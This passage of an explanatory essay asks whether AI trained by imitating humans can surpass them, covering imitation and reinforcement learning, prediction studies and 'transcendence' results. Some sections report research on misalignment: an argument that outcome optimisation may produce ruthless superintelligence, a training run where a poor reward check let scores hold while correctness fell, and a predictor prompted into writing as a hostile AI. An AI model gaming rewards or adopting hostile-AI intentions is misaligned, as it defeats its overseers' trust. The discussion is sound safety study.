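# Can an AI Trained to Imitate Humans Surpass Them? The Imitation Ceiling and What Lies Beyond It

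## Imitation, reinforcement learning and the question of a human ceiling

Imitation learning trains an AI system on records of what someone did. During training, the system is given a situation and predicts what the person did next. Later, in use, it carries out its own predictions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained this way on human writing.

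A system trained to imitate people may pick up their values (roughly, what it steers towards and what it won't do) along with their skills, which reassures some AI safety researchers. But it may also stay about as capable as the people it imitates, and the companies building AI want more than that. Reinforcement learning, the other main approach, rewards a system for getting results. It has no obvious human limit, but nothing in it obviously keeps a system to human ways of doing things either. This has led to a dispute about whether imitation alone can produce superhuman ability and, if it can't, what happens to the human values once another training method takes over.

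### Predicting the next action

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Maia-3 to imitate human chess players, using fast games played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. For each position, the model receives the board, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings, and assigns a probability to every possible move. Training raises the probability of the move the player made. On 884,049 positions from other games, Maia-3's top choice matched the human move 57.1% of the time. Players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, so no model could get near 100%.

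This training doesn't mark moves as good or bad. A beginner's blunder is as correct an answer as a champion's winning move, and because the model is given the players' ratings, it can learn to predict blunders where beginners make them.

Researchers call a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a policy, and a recorded example of a person doing something a demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, define imitation learning as the attempt to approximate the policy of one or more experts from a dataset of their behaviour. The usual training score, in the notation of *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), is

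$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a situation, $a_i$ is the expert's action in it, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives to that action. A lower loss is better.

Suppose 100 drivers reach a crossroads, where 80 turn right and 20 turn left. A model that assigns a 50% probability to each road has an average loss of 0.693 per driver. A model that overstates the majority, with 95% on right and 5% on left, has a loss of 0.640. A model that assigns 80% to right and 20% to left has the lowest possible loss, 0.500. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the model towards the drivers' own mixture, including the minority choice, regardless of which road is better.

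With text, the situation is everything written so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers take a very large amount of text, have a neural network assign a probability to every token that could come next, and adjust the network so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B are small models, yet they were trained on about 15.6 trillion and 36 trillion tokens respectively, according to *Structure Over Scale* (2026). To produce text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again, which turns the network from a predictor into something that acts.

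A base model continues text the way its training data does, so it may not answer a question put to it. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models by reward, the engineer Luv Verma (2026) gives the example of a user who types "What is the capital of France?" and gets back more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because in the training text one quiz question usually follows another. The human-written text counts as demonstrations, even though hardly any of its writers meant to demonstrate anything.

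*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sets out the usual order of the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, and it is still imitation, because the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the model is trained further towards answers that this second network rates highly.

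### Scoring results instead of likeness

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The quantity that training tries to raise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, r(s,a) \,\right]$$

which is the average reward $r$ over actions drawn from the model's own policy. The recorded action $a_i$ has dropped out of the formula. As Verma puts the contrast, imitation maximises the likelihood of tokens that somebody demonstrated, and RL maximises the expected reward of tokens that the model itself produced.

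Suppose the left road in the crossroads example is ten minutes quicker. An imitator still turns left one time in five. A system that earns reward for arriving early tries both roads and ends up turning left nearly always, so the drivers' habits affect only where it starts. Imitation can't make this correction because, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* points out, the learner never observes the results of actions that the expert did not take. An imitator can also do worse than its demonstrators, because small deviations lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where its errors compound.

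Verma encountered a version of this problem with a search agent whose training data included thousands of expert traces. In these traces, a person searched, found the results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On a real question, the trained model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma thinks the model had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile.

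When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code with tests, developers can use that check as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A poor check makes the score unreliable. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Training on human feedback falls somewhere between imitation and other forms of RL, because its reward is a prediction of what people will approve of. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system whose reward comes from human raters cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. They want rewards to come from the environment, such as exam results for a tutoring system or measured strength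 for a system that designs materials.

Search needs no further training. When choosing an action, the system considers several, looks at where each one leads and takes the one with the best result. In self-play, a system generates experience by playing against copies of itself and learns from who wins. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines the two without using human games. It starts from a random network, lets search-assisted copies of that network play each other, trains the network to predict both the moves the search favored and the winner, and repeats.

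Monroe and colleagues trained a network, Leela-CF, on games from one such run, using the same basic design as Maia-3. In a tournament with other chess networks, Leela-CF had an Elo rating of 2374 when it simply played its highest-ranked move, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. Under the usual Elo formula, a rating gap of 92 means the stronger player should score about 63 points in 100 games. All of that gap comes from looking one move ahead, and full engines look much further.

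Monroe and colleagues also trained Leela-CF by prediction, with a loss much like Maia-3's. Maia-3 predicts the moves of Lichess players, while Leela-CF predicts those of an engine backed by search. So prediction itself doesn't impose a human limit. If imitation learning has a human ceiling, it comes from the humans in the data. Search, self-play and RL are interesting because they can supply something other than humans to imitate.

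Chess engines can be stronger than humans without playing like them. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that existing engines, including an open-source version of DeepMind's self-taught AlphaZero, predicted human moves poorly. They built the first Maia engine by training the same kind of network on human games instead.

Search, self-play and RL all choose actions by their results rather than by how closely they match what people do. Together, they can be called "outcome optimisation".

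### Where the ceiling might be

The imitation ceiling is the supposed limit on how competent a system can become by imitation alone. People who assert it often don't specify whose competence sets that limit.

Verma holds that a model imitating a single demonstrator can at best become as good as that demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make the weaker claim that imitation does not in general aim to outperform the expert, which leaves open the possibility that a model does so by accident. The natural extension to many demonstrators is that the model cannot beat the best one of them.

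Many demonstrators together know more than the best of them. Suppose ten doctors from different specialties sit an exam with equal numbers of questions from each specialty. Each doctor gets 95% in their own field and 60% in the others, or 63.5% overall. If the right specialist answers each question, the group gets 95%. An AI trained to imitate these doctors could score at most 63.5% if its ceiling were the best single doctor, but up to 95% if its ceiling were their pooled knowledge. The difference could be very large for a model that has read the writing of millions of people.

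The widest ceiling is everything people have found out and written down, whether or not any of the demonstrators for a particular task knew it. The exam might include questions that none of the ten doctors can answer but that a journal article settled long ago. Silver and Sutton have this limit in mind when they write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human data. They give the example of a system that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and no amount of further copying would have corrected it. People got past each such way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world.

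It is not always clear what counts as part of the human record, though. An unproved theorem may follow from axioms found in any textbook, and two published findings in distant fields may together answer a question that nobody has thought to ask. Silver and Sutton count the new theorem as outside the record. One could also count it as inside, since it follows from what is already there, and then the ceiling is much higher than it first appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) raises the related question of whether predicting all the text on the internet requires more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

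### Measuring distance from human behaviour

To ask whether a system is still close to its human starting point, one needs a measure of closeness. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$, in a situation $s$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The value is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under $\pi_0$.

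Let $\pi_0$ be the drivers at the crossroads, with 80% right and 20% left. The reward-trained system that always turns left is $\log(1/0.2) = 1.609$ nats away from them. A system that always turns right is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.223$ nats away. A system that tosses a coin comes out at

$$0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\,\log\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.223$$

so it sits exactly as far from the drivers as the one that always turns right, although the two behave quite differently. The measure records how far a policy has moved from human behaviour and is blind to whether the move was an improvement.

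The order of the two policies also matters. Measured from the drivers to the always-left system, the divergence is infinite, because most drivers do something that this system never does. Imitation training minimizes the divergence in this order, from the demonstrators to the model. The model at 95% and 5% had a loss of 0.640 against a minimum of 0.500, and the difference of 0.140 is the KL divergence from the drivers' policy to the model's. RL that starts from a human-like policy more often uses the reverse order, as a penalty for straying from that policy.

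### The argument in four steps

The worry about values can now be stated as an argument. In this argument, "the anchor" means whatever in training on human data keeps a model's behaviour and values close to human ones.

1. Imitation cannot take a system far past human competence.
2. Going further takes outcome optimisation, meaning search, self-play or RL.
3. What keeps an imitator's values human is the fact that it imitates.
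4. So the anchor does not reach the capabilities that matter most.

All four steps appear together in Steven Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), but some people hold only some of them. Silver and Sutton assert the first two and regard them as good news. They think a system that learns from its own experience could stay steerable if its reward adapts to what users say they want, so they don't think the fourth step follows.

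The first premise, that imitation has a human ceiling, depends on what the ceiling is. A single model that outscores everyone it learned from refutes the premise if the ceiling is the best individual demonstrator, but is no evidence against it if the ceiling is the whole human record. The second premise, that optimising for outcomes takes a general-purpose system past the ceiling, is a separate claim that someone might doubt even if they accept that a ceiling exists.

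The third is a claim that a base model's values are a by-product of imitation, since nobody writes a rule telling it to be considerate. The argument is that most of the people whose writing it learned to predict do not lie to and betray each other at every opportunity, so a model that predicts them well will mostly not do so either, for much the same reason that its grammar is good.

The short version of the argument leaves out an assumption between the third and fourth steps. Developers usually apply RL to a model that has already learned from human text, so the conclusion follows only if this human starting point loses its influence as optimisation continues. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives one reason to expect this. The training text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a model that RL pushes to that level has to extrapolate how its persona (the character with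 stable traits that it learned from text) would behave there, and the result may not be anything that people would endorse.

If the argument is right, the mostly decent behavior of systems that learned their abilities by imitating people is weak evidence about how the systems that could do the most damage would behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, recalls estimating a 5 to 10% chance of a catastrophic problem from scaling up pretraining alone, and a 20 to 25% chance from enough outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods.

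## What the prediction objective demands, and what a perfect predictor would output

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. This challenges the intuition that a system trained to predict human text can't go far past human competence because it has nothing better than people to learn from. He imagines an online list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever writes the line "8633, 89, 97" can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to work out 89 from 8633. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but the model has to factor their product, a problem whose difficulty much of the internet's encryption relies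 on.

### Harder than being the author

Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, so predicting it well requires predicting the experiment's outcome. An author may spend a week drafting an essay, but the model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers. People make mistakes without planning them, while the predictor has to foresee which mistake a particular author will make at a given point. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who accurately plays a person's errors without being as error-prone as that person. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human, and he would be surprised if a system trained on it thought the way people do.

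One reply on the EA Forum accepts that skill at predicting internet text is not capped at the human level, but disputes most of the conclusions Yudkowsky draws from this. Many neuroscientists think the brain, too, learns by predicting its input, which comes from the senses. A physicist who analyses particle collisions is doing a version of this, and doing it perfectly would mean understanding everything that can be understood. So "being a human" is also a task without an upper limit, and people perform it imperfectly.

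The reply also objects that what a perfect score on a task requires is a poor guide to what a trained system will learn. A model has limited computation, and training moves it to wherever it lowers the loss most. One commenter illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, yet a policy trained on this game would win a third of the time and learn no cryptography. The same may be true of predicting the list of primes. It may also be true of predicting human errors, because running the same faulty process is often the way to predict a systematic error with the least computation, and random errors can't be predicted.

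A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that being human is not enough to solve the training task. Nobody in the exchange disputes the weaker claim, and it is enough to defeat the intuition about the ceiling, because it means that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model predicts as well as a person does. Whether training gets a model that far is an empirical question.

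### People and models at the same guessing game

Language models were already better than people at predicting the next token by 2020. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to read random stretches of web text and guess each next token, showing them the right one after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored around the average. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may exist because people aren't used to how models split text into tokens.

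People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than the models of that time. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor must spread its probability correctly over all of them.

People read predictable words faster, so a model whose probabilities match readers' expectations should explain how long they spend on each word. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better, but from about 2022 this reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, reproduced the pattern with a wide range of models and two sets of reading times, one from eye tracking and one in which each keypress revealed the next word. They attribute this to newer models giving high probability to words that still surprise human readers.

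A language model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a name many readers never knew or have forgotten. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while the training text of a model like Llama 3 is up to 150,000 times as long. Models also keep an exact record of the text in front of them, so when a passage repeats, they give the repeated words a probability close to one. People can't predict repeated words nearly as accurately.

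These are both advantages of memory, whereas Yudkowsky's example of the primes calls for reasoning. A system trained on far more text than a person could read can beat people at prediction without reasoning better than they do. The finding that models predict text better than people is solid, but it is weaker evidence for superhuman intelligence than it sounds.

Models gain less from memorisation when they are tested on text published after their training data ends. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) used sentences from such news articles. The 184 volunteers saw the first 70 characters of a sentence and guessed the next character until they got it right, a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised in 1951. The number of guesses gives a range for a person's uncertainty rather than an exact value, and the volunteers' was between 0.60 and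 1.20 bits per character, where lower is better. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, scored 0.980, and the largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.717.

The largest Gemma therefore beat the pessimistic estimate of human skill but not the optimistic one. The human figures also depend on which sessions are counted. Lavreniuk and colleagues discarded the worst 65%, reasoning that unpaid volunteers lose interest. Keeping every session would have given an upper figure of 1.83, and keeping only the best fifth would have given 0.90. They also suspect that the models were overfitted to news writing. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes a more basic objection to such comparisons. Shannon's game rewards a player for naming the right letter, while language modelling requires estimating probabilities, and a good ranking of guesses does not guarantee good probabilities.

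Models that predict text better than people do are still imperfect at predicting which words people will choose. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with a word. One was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", where the most common answer was "hive". When about three-quarters of the people gave the same word, the best-matching model gave it a probability of only about a quarter. Larger models matched people better, and the largest tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

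### Continuing a mediocre author

Suppose training went all the way, so that a model gave every continuation exactly the probability with which people write it. Its output would still be only as good as the author it was continuing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the target of pretraining as a mixture over authors. With a sum in place of their integral, it is

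$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(x \mid c, z)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $x$ is what comes next, and $z$ is the unseen author, including their beliefs, mood and goals. The model in effect infers who is writing and then continues as that person would.

Suppose nine in ten posters on a forum are novices, who answer a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and the rest are experts, who answer correctly 95% of the time. Given only the question, a perfect predictor writes the right answer with probability $0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.365$. If earlier posts show that the writer is a novice, the probability drops to 0.30. Even if the model can work out the right answer, always giving it would increase the model's loss, because novices mostly write something else.

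In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus called the model in this picture a "simulator". On this view, the model can play characters with any goals and any level of skill up to its own, and the text shows the character's skill rather than the model's. Yudkowsky rejects both "simulator" and "imitator" because he thinks working out exactly who is speaking is harder than being that speaker. On both views, though, a model playing a poor chess player would output the moves of a poor player and lose.

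Kang and colleagues measured how near real models come to this ideal. They took seven open models, each as a base model and again after its further training as an assistant, called post-training. The two versions then scored what people had really written next in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and people planning trips together. The score is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. They also had each model score text that it had generated itself. A perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both, on average. The Reddit results for four of the pairs were:

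| Model | Version | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | Base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B | Post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Base | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 |

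The base models are a bit more erratic than the people they learned from. The post-trained models are mostly less erratic. They assign high probability to the text they produce and low probability to what people write.

The human writers' unpredictability adds the same amount to the loss of both versions of a model, so the difference between their losses is a difference in KL divergence. Post-training therefore moved Qwen3 14B about $\log(86.0/13.3) = 1.87$ nats per token further from the Reddit writers, but moved Mistral 24B only about 0.23. The size of the shift evidently depends a great deal on the developer's choice of post-training. Some of the gap between the base and post-trained models may also come from the prompts, because the base models received only the conversation while the post-trained ones received instructions to play the user.

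In one of the trip-planning conversations, the user has a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating, and the other person opens by asking how they are. The human user and the base model both just say they're fine, while the post-trained model starts listing requirements. Over the whole collection, human users expressed an average of 0.9 wishes per message, base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and post-trained models between 2.8 and 6.6.

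### What the output hides

If a model's output is limited by the author it is continuing, the model may be able to compute more than its output shows. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue on LessWrong, dxu and habryka discuss whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before it could successfully imitate human writing. habryka strongly expects such a model to develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as memorising facts, predicting the next token and writing code quickly.

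The training objective doesn't determine how a model makes its predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found a method that nobody designed and no human writer uses. Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare that position with the length of the line.

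A comment on the EA Forum reply suggests a way to test how much of a model's useful ability depends on human thinking. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which help the model for the same reason they help people. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects, and copying human steps to be more useful for most work. The source of an ability also matters for the model's values, because reenacting human reasoning brings along some of what people care about while they reason. An ability like the one for line breaks has no such connection.

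### Asking for a smarter author

A prompt can improve a predictor's answers by changing the author it infers. If the prompt in the forum example includes three correct answers by the same poster, the probability that this poster is an expert rises from 10% to 78%, and a perfect predictor gets the next question right 81% of the time. More correct answers raise this accuracy towards 95%, but no further, because an average over authors can't exceed the best of them.

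*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when someone asks a language model for an author better than any in its training data. The paper treats the model as a predictor of what a camera pointed at the internet would show. In this framing, the prompt is text the camera has already shown, and the model predicts what comes next. If the prompt describes work that no person could have done, the model still has to find the most likely explanation for how such a text came to exist.

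A text that claims to be extraordinary might be a joke. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a page titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious book or an April Fools' post. Or the claim might be false, and the text might be what someone today would write under that title. If nobody today could plausibly have a superhuman skill, a model that predicts present-day text can't show that skill when given such a title, even if it has it. Dating the text to the future may not help. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 newspaper excerpts dated after 2022, it often classified them as fake, even when it had classified the same excerpts with earlier dates as real.

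They worry most that the text came from an AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was most likely played by two exceptional humans. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer. The forum example shows how this happens. Suppose one poster in 10,000 copies answers from a program that is never wrong. A short run of correct answers still points to an expert, because experts are far more common. But an expert gets one answer in 20 wrong, so after 135 correct answers in a row the program becomes the more probable author. Anyone who keeps raising the standard in the prompt will eventually get what the predictor predicts a machine would write.

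Hubinger and colleagues had some anecdotal evidence of this. When they asked text-davinci-002 to write an article on the future of AI, the article ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. They point out that OpenAI had trained this model further after pretraining, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

A predictor asked to write as a superhuman AI would output its own best guess at what such an AI would write, and that guess might include bad intentions. This could be dangerous even if the predictor weren't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow. In this scenario the anchor to human behavior fails without any search, self-play or RL, because it depended on the predicted author being human and the prompt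 asked for an author who couldn't be.

Several methods could make a model more likely to predict text by a human author than by an AI. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, making advanced AI less likely. Developers could also train only on text from before AI writing became common, or filter AI writing out. None of these methods rules out an AI author, because the model may still give some probability to a powerful AI that already exists and could have faked whatever the prompt describes. If the described situation is less likely to be real than to have been faked by such an AI, the AI is the better explanation.

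Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning might safely reach what any conceivable human or group of humans could do, but that going further would almost certainly make the model predict an AI's output instead of a human's. This ceiling is higher than what the best individual in the data could do, and possibly higher than everything in the human record. A good enough predictor could be asked for the results a research team would reach after decades of work that nobody has done. The proposal is theoretical and assumes a predictor far better than the models they had. They advise trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers stop improving, because asking for more than the model can do adds risk without any benefit.

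### Predicting nature

A predictor trained on data that no one authored is not bound by an author's limits. A weather model, for example, can learn from pairs of records, the state of the atmosphere at one time and its state some hours later, with a loss much like a language model's. A perfect predictor of the atmosphere would give tomorrow's weather as far as the measurements determine it, while a perfect predictor of forecasters' bulletins would repeat the forecasters' mistakes.

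Google DeepMind trained its model GenCast on decades of such records and reported in *Nature* in December 2024 that it was more accurate than the leading operational forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that forecast, began running its own learned model alongside its physics simulation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. These models are being compared with the best simulations people have built, a much harder standard than any human forecaster's unaided judgement. Human knowledge still enters the training data, because the historical records combine observations with a physics simulation that fills the gaps between them.

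Protein structure is a similar case. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, mainly by training on structures that laboratories had determined experimentally. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, an accuracy no biologist can reach by looking at a sequence.

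Neither system learned from demonstrations of a person solving the problem, and neither pursues a goal in the world, so they are counterexamples to the claim that surpassing human level always requires optimising for outcomes. But both are narrow, and the claim is about general-purpose systems. Text contains some similar evidence, in results sections, instrument logs and news reports of how things turned out, so a language model learns partly from the world as well as from the people describing it. But many things people want from a more capable AI, such as running a company better than anyone has, have no large archive of correct answers to predict.

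A model that predicts nature doesn't choose anything. GenCast, which forecasts weather, has no human author to imitate and no aim, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether it keeps human values. A team that wants a new enzyme still has to search candidate sequences for one whose predicted structure suits its purpose. That search is outcome optimisation towards a goal the team sets.

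## How a model can outperform every person it learned from

A model can score higher than everyone whose work it learned to imitate, even though nothing in its training marks an answer as good or bad. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Mistakes that differ from person to person can cancel out. The model can answer each question the way people who know the subject would. It can also combine facts that different people know into an answer that none of them had.

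### Why copying the mixture is not enough

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the phenomenon its name and a definition. In their setting, $k$ experts produce the training data, and $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ in situation $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, and $R(f)$ is the average reward that a policy $f$ earns over a set of test situations. A model $\hat f$ trained by imitation achieves transcendence if

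$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The model learns by prediction and never receives the reward, which is used only afterwards to compare it with the experts. The model outperforms them if its average reward over the whole test is higher than the best expert's. This can happen even if, on each question, at least one expert does better than the model.

Suppose that all the experts are equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. A perfect imitator then learns the average of their policies. If it samples its answers in proportion to those probabilities, its score is

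$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The first step holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the score of the average policy is the average of the scores. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A model that imitates three experts who are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time will therefore be right 60% of the time, however much data it is trained on.

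This proof assumes that the model samples in proportion to its probabilities and that the experts contribute equally in every situation. A model can beat the best expert if either assumption fails.

### Outvoting mistakes

A program that samples from a model can sharpen the probabilities first. The usual method raises each one to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

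$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31 at a temperature of 0.5 and 98–2 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model comes closer to always giving its most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that expert by always giving its most probable answer.

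To see why the most probable answer might be better, take a type of chess position with two candidate moves, one of which is right. Eleven players each find the right move in 60% of these positions, independently of one another. A model that copies one of them at random is right 60% of the time. A model that has learned how the players divide in each position, say seven to four, and always takes the more popular move is right whenever at least six of them are:

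$$\sum_{j=6}^{11} \binom{11}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,11-j} \approx 0.75$$

With 101 such players the figure is about 98%. Low-temperature sampling is in effect a majority vote among the people in the training data.

Voting helps only if the voters make independent mistakes. If all eleven players learned from the same book and go wrong in the same positions, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each player. When most players share a misconception, voting makes the result worse. Suppose some positions contain a tempting wrong move, and each player finds the right one only 40% of the time. A majority of eleven then finds it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. In these positions, the sharpened model plays worse than any of the people it learned from.

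With more than two options, a vote can pick the right one even when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose one player chooses bad move A 60% of the time and the right move B 40% of the time, while another chooses bad move C 60% of the time and B 40%. Their average is A 30%, B 40% and C 30%, so a model that learns this average and samples at a temperature near zero almost always plays B.

The votes can even all come from one inconsistent person. Zhang and colleagues analyse an expert who sometimes picks a move at random and otherwise plays correctly. If there are ten legal moves and the expert picks at random 90% of the time, they play the right move 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. A sharpened copy of the expert, which always plays the expert's most frequent move, is therefore always right.

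Psychologists saw a weaker version of this effect in people more than fifty years ago. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from questionnaire scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple linear formula to predict the clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. A formula gives the same answer to the same case every time, whereas a tired or distracted clinician may not.

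Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised the correlation to 0.35. The best single clinician still did better, at 0.39. Averaging doesn't guarantee beating the best individual, because it gives poor judges as much weight as good ones. A formula fitted to the averaged ratings brought no further gain, perhaps because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

Goldberg's result has held up fairly well, but the gains are modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found that such formulas beat the people they modelled on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts.

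Abreu and colleagues built a test for language models in which they controlled who knew what. They kept the structure of a database of real facts but replaced every name with an invented one, so no model could have learned the answers beforehand. The new database had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, such as where a character named Glimmerhold died. A hundred simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about these entities. Each expert had true beliefs about a random 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest.

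Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on ten million of these paragraphs. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%. On an average fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer while the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is usually the most common.

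The model beat every individual by a factor of four, but voting did not capture everything the group knew. The chance that all 100 experts are wrong about a particular fact is $0.8^{100}$, or about one in five billion, so someone who could always tell which expert to believe would get almost everything right.

A crowd of people can also play better than its individual members by voting. In spring 2025, Chess.com let anyone join a team that voted on its moves against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. More than 143,000 people joined, and the team drew in 32 moves (Michigan Public, 2025). This was one game, and the votes weren't independent, because players could debate each move before voting, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

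### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory by training small networks, called ChessFormers, to predict the text of chess games from Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games between players rated at most 1000, and two others had rating caps of 1300 and 1500. Each then played 300 games against three strengths of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

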